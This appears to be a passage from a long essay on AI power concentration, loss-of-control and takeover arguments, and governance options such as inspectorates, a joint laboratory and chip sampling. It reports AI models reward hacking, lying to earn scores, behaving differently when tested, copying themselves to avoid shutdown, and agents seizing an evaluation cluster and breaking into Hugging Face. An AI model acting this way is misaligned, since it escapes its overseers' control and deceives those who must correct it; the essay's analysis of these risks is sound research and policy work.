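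Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. That is doubtful for an AI system that could run a company by itself, since a firm without human staff has no old workflows to change and no one to retrain. They also leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, but the case for dominance rests largely on military uses. An army at war may accept failure rates that no hospital would, and it doesn't need to wait for a regulator.

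### How a lead would erode

Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor is ahead of the rest, and he considered leaked information among the most important. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, but the first farmers and industrialists gained much less over their neighbours, which Hanson attributes mainly to how easily others could copy them. In AI, information leaks when engineers change employers, researchers publish papers, and governments spy. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how quickly a competitor can use its output to make further progress.

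A simple model makes it easier to see how leaks and speed interact. Let $G$ be the gap between leader and follower, counted in doublings of capability. Suppose that the leader's own research outpaces the follower's by $d$ doublings a month, and that leaks close a fraction $s$ of the gap each month:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = d - sG$$

The gap settles at $d/s$ doublings, where $d$ is the number of doublings the leader would gain on the follower each month without leaks, and $s$ is the share of the gap that leaks close each month. If the leader and follower do research at the same pace, $d$ is zero and leaks eventually close the gap. If leaks close a tenth of the gap each month, a leader that gains one doubling a year ends up about 1.8 times as capable as the follower, and one that gains a doubling a month ends up about a thousand times as capable. Leaks through job changes and journal articles happen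 at human speed, so they may be too slow to matter once AI systems do the research, but theft of a finished model is not limited to that speed.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a prominent advocate of spreading capability, accepts that faster-than-exponential growth would widen a lead. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing capacity by 100, because whoever made it could use it to find the other possible improvements before anyone else. Secrecy could also increase, as Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that the AI industry is starting to share knowledge less openly.

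A follower can also learn from what the leader sells. In a technique called distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without knowing how the research was done. To prevent this completely, the leader would have to keep its best model to itself and give up the revenue, which is hard for a company that has borrowed heavily to build it. A government project, or a company that valued faster research above sales, could make that choice more easily. Distillation can't put the follower ahead, since it copies only what the stronger model already does.

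The leader's need for physical production and official permission gives followers time to catch up. A company that designs a better weapon or medicine with AI still needs factories, suppliers, government contracts and approvals, which others can withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the driverless-car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence after a worse safety record. Hanson notes that dependence on suppliers also spreads the gains, because a winner enriches the firms it buys from. A leader that could seize what it needed, or build its own supply chain with robots, would escape this constraint, but it would already need a good deal of power to do so.

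Customers have their own reasons to keep a second supplier in business. In the early 1980s IBM wanted more than one source for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel licensed its design to a competitor, AMD. A government that relied on a foreign company for its most capable AI would have a stronger motive, since the company or its home state could cut off access in a crisis. It might fund a domestic developer even if the models were worse and cost more. Hanson adds that competitors can buy shares in each other, so that the losers of a race still own part of the winnings. He compares this to the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who lend to the great powers of the First World War and can buy control of a country that threatens them. Both arrangements would fail if the leader in the race decided to ignore property rights.

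### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and the outcome by 2030 is either something like utopia or human extinction. In the version that ends in extinction, the AI of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, gains the trust of its makers and the government, then kills humanity with a bioweapon. That July Buterin wrote a reply, which Kokotajlo republished with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025).

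Buterin's timelines are longer than those in *AI 2027*, but for the sake of argument he accepts most of the scenario and disputes the ending. He objects that the scenario gives very advanced technology to the attacker and almost none to anyone else. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against airborne disease. He also thinks people would probably have wearable devices that could make and inject treatments against new infections. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. An attack might still be terrible, but he doubts it would be the clean victory the scenario describes.

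Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that real events would be messier than the scenario. His main objection is the gap between the strongest AI and the second-strongest. He fears that a defender six months behind would lose during an intelligence explosion, because the stronger system could devise an attack the defender had not foreseen or sabotage the defender's countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would also need an AI that reliably did what people wanted, and he expects the extra work this requires to take more than three months.

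Tom Davidson, who also researches AI takeover, is less worried about the delay. He argues that an attacker would need years to build large-scale physical infrastructure, so a defender six months behind would still have time to act. He sees this as a reason not to merge the leading companies into a single project. Whether Kokotajlo or Davidson is right depends on the attack's breakout time and on whether the defender would notice it in advance. Drone factories are visible, but a cyberattack or a small laboratory's work on a virus might give no warning.

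Other commenters doubted that the second-strongest AI would be on humanity's side. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, noted that companies train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so even a thousand developers might produce systems with the same faults. Lukas Finnveden thought that several systems hostile to humans would probably cooperate against them and divide the gains. Buterin's defence works only if the systems have different loyalties as well as different owners, which competition between companies does not guarantee.

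### Wide distribution as a safeguard

In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the political case for spreading AI widely. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’*, he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe, and argued that it should mainly empower individuals. He expects widely distributed AI to create more jobs than it destroys, because people could start businesses without raising much capital. He thinks small firms would then play a larger part in the economy.

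How much control people would gain depends on whether they receive the model itself or only access to it. A person who uses a superintelligent assistant through Meta's servers can do so only for as long as Meta allows. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, can keep using it whatever the company decides. Only open-weight models, or something like them, would protect people if a company changed its mind. They also can't be recalled, which is why Amodei has urged more caution about them. Meta competes with companies that sell access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in its position, just as Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite position.

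Kapoor and Narayanan make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They compare efforts to stop the spread of AI with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear effort took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no comparable obstacle in AI. The main techniques are public, and they think rival states can match the best models within months.

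They consider chip export controls modest but think they do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public. To do that, a government would have to license models before release, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit the movement of researchers. The United States once tried something similar with encryption. It restricted exports, sought a way for officials to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

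The encryption case shows that a government can overestimate a technology's danger and underestimate its uses. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because encryption gave criminals privacy, not the ability to kill millions of people. Chips are also a physical bottleneck, though some would evade controls. A government that controlled them might slow the training of new models, even if it could do nothing about models already released.

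### If attack is easier than defence

The best-known form of the objection to wide distribution is in Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly useful ones and some mixed ones, but it may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electricity. Some of the billions of people alive would do it, so civilisation would survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, and with some form of global governance if states posed a similar danger.

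The objection needs very few malicious people. Let $n$ be the number of people or groups with the capability, $p$ the chance that any one of them attempts an attack in a given year, and $q$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. If they act independently, the chance of at least one successful attack that year is

$$P = 1-(1-pq)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is one in a million and every attempt succeeds. With ten holders, the yearly risk is one in 100,000. With a million holders, it is 63 per cent. To reduce that to about one in a thousand, defenders would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts.

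Buterin wants that kind of defence. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because hunting wolves requires a dominant power that watches everyone, and a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is available, but he points out that societies can't give everyone body armour, so they deal with murder by catching murderers. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, in which the most powerful systems have to be trustworthy.

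Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders gain from the same tools as attackers. Programs that search software for security flaws have long worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them for free. They became standard tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. In biology, an attacker with good instructions still has to get materials and equipment and learn practical skills, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

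They concede that attackers do not have to wait for the slow adoption that holds back ordinary uses of AI. They also note that defenders took time to adjust to the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk. The defences they recommend require money and coordination, and they describe governments' record so far as underwhelming. Yudkowsky presses the same point in his comment on Buterin's essay, asking why, if defence naturally keeps up, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions by the time the first cases appeared.

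Defenders have an advantage in cybersecurity because a company can find a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines within days, but nobody can update human immune systems that way. Supporters of wide distribution therefore have to show that defence would work in the field that is hardest to defend as well as in the average one, and that somebody would pay for it before the first attack. Those who want to restrict the most capable models have to show that an attack would still be cheap once the attacker had done the physical work, and that restrictions would last longer than the few months Kapoor and Narayanan expect. They also need a reason to trust whoever keeps the restricted models, since a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the holder seizes power would equal the risk from a million well-defended users in the example above.

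## The view that nobody would control it

People who argue about whether one holder or many would be safer assume that someone can control a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in a book whose title states their conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think it makes no difference whether the builder is American or Chinese, a company or a government, because the system would not stay under its builder's control. Rendall and colleagues rely on much of the same argument but treat this outcome as a serious possibility, not a certainty.

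### From training to takeover

The argument begins with the fact that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the system tries things, receives a reward when the result scores well, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned the reward. The score measures behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model rewarded when its computer program passes a set of tests might come to aim at writing correct programs, passing tests or impressing whoever marks the work. While the tests are good, all three aims earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first. The aims lead to different behaviour when the model finds an unintended way to pass the tests, or works in conditions unlike those of its training. A separate and older worry is that designers will specify the wrong objective,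 and that the system will follow it even if it understands what they wanted.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) offers evidence for this first step. In the lectures it presents, Paul Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself.

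A wrong goal is dangerous only if it gives the system a reason to act against people. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing capacity, and almost any goal fails if somebody switches the system off. A system that plans well may therefore try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its goal. It could do this without being hostile or conscious. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared such a system to an engineer whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill.

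Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the usefulness of power depends on a system's objective and constraints, so a capable system would not necessarily seek it. A system translating a document by noon gains little from acquiring power, while one maximising a company's profits for twenty years might gain a great deal. The argument that AI would seek power is therefore strongest for long, open-ended tasks, which companies and states have strong reasons to delegate. Rendall and colleagues add that states will want AI that expands their own influence, and that states which don't pursue power may fall behind those that do.

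Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would work out what is right and act on it. This requires that all sufficiently intelligent beings reach the same moral conclusions, which is contested, and that reaching them is enough to motivate action.

People could still correct a system with bad goals if they could see what it was doing and stop it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they could do either with a superintelligence. It would have reason to hide its aims, and current frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. It could avoid shutdown by running copies of itself elsewhere or by persuading people to leave it on. Rendall and colleagues compare humans to small children trying to control an adult. The best time to intervene would be before the system became superintelligent, but humans and the AI could then each have reason to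 strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. Humans might fear that the AI was about to gain the advantage, while the AI might expect them to shut it down.

The speed of the transition matters because engineers usually make a technology safe by finding out how it fails and fixing it. Let $f$ be the chance that a generation of AI systems has goals its makers did not intend, and that nobody notices before it builds the next generation. If this chance is the same each time and the failures are independent, the chance that control survives $n$ generations is

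$$(1-f)^n$$

If $f$ is 5 per cent, people lose control within ten generations about 40 per cent of the time. If they had time to study each generation, and what they learned halved the chance of failure in the next, that figure would fall to about 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the same technical problem is more dangerous when the generations follow each other quickly. If a failure produces a superintelligence that resists correction, people may have no chance to use what they learn from the failure.

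Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running events on Earth as humans do today, with a person no more able to stop them than to stop the American military. He puts the chance at roughly even if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but he hopes they won't and that the chance will therefore be much lower. He also says that no quantitative model or comparable past event could settle the number. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent of respondents gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

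Some people building these systems share the concern. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quotes another insider, who said the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

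### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues use the argument about control to revise an older argument about arms races. As in earlier arms races, a state that races may be overtaken by its rival or provoke a war. Loss of control adds a third danger.

Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead to war. Faster development of military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might let machines take part in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they would win. Either might attack early if it feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over research that looked harmless, but think it more likely if the rival's systems were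 visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

A race would also make loss of control more likely. Developers would have less time to work on alignment and would move money and people away from it. Secrecy would make public debate harder, and the two sides would find it harder to cooperate on safety. Developers in formal models of races face the same pressure to neglect safety.

It is less clear than American politicians suggest that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people and organisations associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly fit that story, although they cannot rule out a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues worry that the United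 States could start a race by trying to win one it assumes is already under way.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose control even if every AI system did what its operator wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and states serve human interests as well as they do. People deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions need human work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too.

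If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, people lose much of this influence. Most income no longer reaches them as wages, and a strike has little effect on an employer who does not need workers. A government that raises most of its money from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition pushes in this direction even if nobody wants the result. Companies that have humans check every decision fall behind those that don't. Employing a person involves payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly do not apply to AI. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI even more attractive to employers.

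Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 6 per cent. Workers together earn as much as before, but their smaller share gives their preferences much less effect on what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment, and ordinary measures of prosperity might not show it. It becomes absolute if AI systems also bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities.

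Solving the alignment problem for each system would not prevent this. An AI that runs a company as its owner wants still adds to the pressure on other owners to replace their staff. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments could easily step in, because the companies that gained from automation could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and then grow even richer.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that this account leaves out most of what people would do in response. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, and thinks that expecting superintelligence could itself cause major social conflict before it arrives.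 His examples from the history of technology show that people help to decide how an invention is used, though he acknowledges that they are only loose guides to AI.

Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less plausible, but conflict does not guarantee that people keep their influence. People can resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them, and a rapid transition would shorten that period. By Sienicki and Sienicki's test, giving decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically take them back.

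### The quarrel over a handover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without anyone choosing to give it up. In late 2026, the AI companies argued publicly about whether some of their own people would give it up deliberately.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard in October. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, gives his own views and not the company's. It describes a common but rarely stated expectation that AI will end human primacy. Ball imagined a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than any human. If people only slowed the company down, its owners would have a strong incentive to stop taking part, and competition would give other owners the same incentive.

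Ball opposes this outcome. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* (2026), he would halt development of the kinds of AI system that threaten human primacy, restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The Salient objected that these measures could create a monopoly. They would reduce the danger from AI systems by giving more power to the people in charge of them.

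Other people regard a handover as the best result still available. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who said he did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. He thought it much better than everyone dying. One conversation does not show how common this view is, though Teslo heard similar things from others in San Francisco.

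In November Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that Wang was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's model Claude. Nobody had verified the proof. Wang also warned that humanity could lose control of AI that improved itself without constraint, and called on the whole industry to change course.

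Axios then reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei believed humans would and should safely hand over authority to AI (Yeni Şafak, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, 2026). Anthropic rejected this account, and a spokesperson said that Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

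Amodei himself replied on 25 November, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026) reprints. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions than democracy can provide, but that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to rule by AI. He distinguished governing the world from particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often wants AI to do. He accepted limits even on tasks, saying that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

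Altman, Wang and Amodei therefore all publicly reject a handover. They also hold senior posts at competing companies, so each has a commercial reason to present himself as the defender of human control. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger thezvi argues that none of their companies has a plan that would avoid a handover. The only alternative he knows of that is not at least as bad as a handover is to refrain from building superintelligence. OpenAI tried to offer another in December, when it proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed humans.

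Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks may also be hard to maintain. If an AI drafts every budget, and the officials who approve the budgets cannot judge the alternatives, the officials keep formal authority but the AI makes most of the decisions. This could happen without any single delegated task looking like a transfer of power.

### Could control keep up?

The case for loss of control assumes that AI capability will outgrow people's ability to manage it. Sienicki and Sienicki write the difference as

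$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the equation cannot give a forecast. It does help to separate two claims. A growing gap does not prove that control has failed, since existing safeguards may still have a margin to spare. A constant gap does not prove that people are safe, since the safeguards may already be inadequate.

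AI could also improve control. Monitoring systems can read and check far more than human supervisors can, and they get better as AI does. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, as thezvi summarises him, thinks people could stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and keeping aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones. Barak does not think the world is on course to do this. His plan also needs a limit on the pace of progress, and thezvi says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. If developers train the monitors the same way as the systems being monitored, both may have the same faults, a problem Demski also warned of with competing companies' models. Amodei, like OpenAI, warns that people may not be able to trust safety research done by AI.

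Another objection is that the evidence comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that research on existing models can show particular ways that models fail, but not how likely human extinction is. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, adapt and survive would all fail. Evidence that a model cheats on a test supports only an early step in that argument.

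Christiano draws a stronger conclusion from recent incidents. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. He argues that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not try to take over completely. But those two missing behaviors are the parts of the argument with the least evidence. The incident is good evidence that capable systems can pursue a goal past the limits their operators set, but much weaker evidence that they would go on to seek power over people.

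James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Evidence about weaker systems is the only kind available before a superintelligence exists, so direct proof would come too late to use. This reasoning justifies precautions, but it does not show that the chance of disaster is 50 per cent rather than 5 per cent.

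### What the winner would be exposed to

If a superintelligence escapes control, its builder has no special protection. A country may have a decisive advantage over every other country but none over its own AI. Its citizens would then be as exposed as people in the rival country it defeated and in countries that never took part.

This reduces the value of winning a race. Let $V$ be the value to a country of winning and keeping control, $U$ the value to it of a rival's winning and keeping control, and $c$ the chance that nobody keeps control. If $c$ is the same whoever wins, and losing control is equally bad for the country in either case, then the benefit of winning over losing is

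$$(1-c)(V-U)$$

A 50 per cent chance of losing control halves the value of coming first. Losing to a more careful rival can even be better than winning. Suppose a country values its own controlled victory ($V$) at 100, a rival's controlled victory ($U$) at 40 and loss of control at zero. If it has a 70 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, it can expect 30 from winning, but 32 from a victory by a rival whose risk is 20 per cent. By this calculation, racing is the better choice if the rival is more likely to lose control, or if the rival's controlled victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

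On the slower route, people who live on wages would lose influence before the owners of AI companies, who might become extremely rich. Ball leaves open whether a few people would keep power or everyone would eventually lose it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition also pushes owners to give decisions to AI, so their wealth might protect them only for a time.

The risk of suddenly losing control of a superintelligence gives even rival states a reason to help each other, because no state benefits when another loses control of one. Rendall and colleagues therefore think that any country that learns how to align a superintelligence should share the method. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

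## The view that control should be held in common

A superintelligence would affect everyone, whether or not its builders kept control of it, so some people think no single company or state should decide when to build one or what to do with it. They disagree about who should decide instead. A common authority might only inspect what others build, or it might own the only laboratory allowed to build a superintelligence.

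Infobae, drawing on a report in The Information, says Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in the week of 13 October 2026 that the race for the most advanced AI could end in three ways. In the first, an international agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing capacity developers worldwide use. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. In the second, the leading AI companies would merge into one organisation like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that mostly European states run jointly. In the third, one developer would build a system that improves itself, pull far ahead economically and cut off its rivals' supply of chips.

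Altman called the third outcome "terrible". He nicknamed it the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said the winner could "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI models. The nickname is a little unfair. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave destroying the world's GPUs as an example of an act drastic enough to stop others from building an AI that would kill everyone, and he doubts that anyone could yet control a system able to do it.

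Altman reportedly preferred the inspectorate, and OpenAI planned to decide within a year which path to promote. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, he also told staff that the company must not lose ground to competitors. These positions are compatible if the companies face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which each side would accept limits if the others did but races until they do.

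Altman's list leaves out several designs. A government could nationalise the leading developers. Nick Bostrom suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that companies should keep developing AI, but people anywhere in the world should be able to buy shares in them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

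| Design | Who could start, stop or inspect a training run | Who would have access | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Developers start runs; the agency inspects them and limits computing capacity | Developers' customers | A powerful state hides a run or expels the inspectors |
| Joint laboratory | Member states, through a common council | Member states | The laboratory, or a majority of its members, dominates everyone else |
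| Nationalisation | One government | Whoever that government chooses | Officials abuse their monopoly, or other states race |
| Open global investment | Company directors, under the host government's rules | Customers; shareholders anywhere receive profits | The host government overrides foreign shareholders |
| SAFA | Developers; outside testers examine models before release | Developers' customers | Companies write weak standards or ignore them |

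### Inspecting what others build

Altman's agency would have much more power than the IAEA does. The IAEA checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it can't shut down a reactor. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets those five states keep nuclear weapons and exempts them from the inspections it imposes on other members. A close copy of the IAEA for AI would therefore have the least power over the United States and China, the countries that most need inspecting.

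Inspectors' warnings are also useful only if governments have enough time to act on them. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to respond and still failed to prevent the test. In a rapid transition, a state that expelled AI inspectors might need only a few months to gain the advantage it wanted.

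An audit before release might also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. That incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic happened before the systems reached customers. In an intelligence explosion, the most important use of a new model would also be inside the company, helping to build the next one.

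Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wants regular checks inside companies, perhaps every three months. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she argues that commercial pressure to launch could lead companies to rush any test before release. Regular checks would also cover models that a company never sells but that employees could misuse or spies could steal.

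To find a run that a developer wanted to hide, inspectors would probably have to look at the chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. If inspectors examine a fraction $f$ of all chips, and a forbidden run uses $k$ of them, the chance that they examine at least one chip from the run is

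$$P = 1-(1-f)^k$$

If inspectors checked one chip in a thousand, they would catch a training run on 10,000 chips more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but a run on 500 chips only 39 per cent of the time. Better algorithms let developers do the same training on fewer chips, and an intelligence explosion would improve algorithms quickly. Inspectors would have to check a growing share of the world's chips to keep the same chance of catching a run. They would also need to know where the chips were, and sampling can't find a data centre that a government has kept off the register.

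Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, worries more about the controls than about evasion. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he warns that global control of AI could require dangerous surveillance and central power, and prefers more flexible, decentralised rules. His objection applies strongly to the agency that Altman described. If it controlled the world's computing capacity, it could decide which companies, universities and countries were able to do AI research. An agency that only counted chips and reported large training runs would have less power to abuse, but governments would have to act on its reports.

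### One laboratory for everyone

A joint laboratory would remove the pressure that makes companies cut corners, because its members would not compete with one another. Researchers could spend six months checking a model without fear that another member would overtake them. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who has suggested a CERN for AI. The News International describes a single consortium that would do the main companies' research and supply the resulting models to participating countries.

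The comparison with CERN fails on access. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A laboratory with a dangerous model could not publish the model's parameters, so its members would have to agree on who could use the model and for what. Armies would also want access. A physics laboratory can avoid most of these disputes because its discoveries don't give whoever holds them power over other people.

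Voting would be another difficulty. CERN gives each member state one vote. A country that contributed most of the chips and engineers would probably not accept the same vote as everyone else, but smaller members would have little control if votes were weighted by contribution. China might object to a laboratory dominated by the United States and its allies, as Stalin objected to the Baruch plan, and the United States might object to one in which most of the world's governments had an equal vote.

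Starting a run could require more votes than stopping one. If ten members needed seven votes to start a run, any four could block it, and the rules could let any three halt a run already under way. Such rules would protect members from a reckless majority, but they would also let a few governments obstruct the laboratory for political reasons. If countries outside the laboratory were still racing, the members might be tempted to drop these safeguards.

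A successful joint laboratory could become the concentrated power that its supporters want to avoid. Altman said in July that it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, Infobae reports. A laboratory with the only superintelligence could have that much power, even if dozens of states had founded it. Its council could restrain the laboratory only while members understood what the staff and systems were doing and could still enforce a decision. Bostrom's concern about a bad singleton applies here too.

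Someone outside the joint laboratory would therefore have to inspect it, so it is less of an alternative to an inspectorate than Altman's list suggests. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, but a mistake in the one remaining place would affect everybody.

### One government or many shareholders

Nationalisation would put training runs under public authority without waiting for an international agreement. If the government is elected, its citizens have some say in the result. But the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and everyone else would depend on an American government they cannot vote out. Nationalisation would also confirm other states' fears that they are in a race.

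This dependence can arise even when companies are private. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order also cut off allied governments. The US president had insisted in a memorandum on AI and national security that no supplier should be able to cut off the United States in this way.

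The June order supports Thierer's concern about government overreach better than a hypothetical world authority does. Officials may have had good reason to act, but the order raised questions about what evidence they had and how anyone could challenge their decision. A power to stop dangerous models needs a review procedure, which has to be quick if an order can cut off hospitals or allied governments.

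Bostrom's open global investment model would change ownership more than day-to-day control. Directors would still decide when to start and stop training runs, within safety rules set by the host government. People and institutions in other countries could buy shares and would gain if the company succeeded. He thinks the model is more practical than founding a new international organisation, because it relies on existing company law, stock markets and property rights.

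Some public ownership already exists. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the biggest initial offering in history according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But shareholders may not have enough votes to control a company, and people without savings can't buy shares at all. Governments could widen ownership by buying stakes for their citizens.

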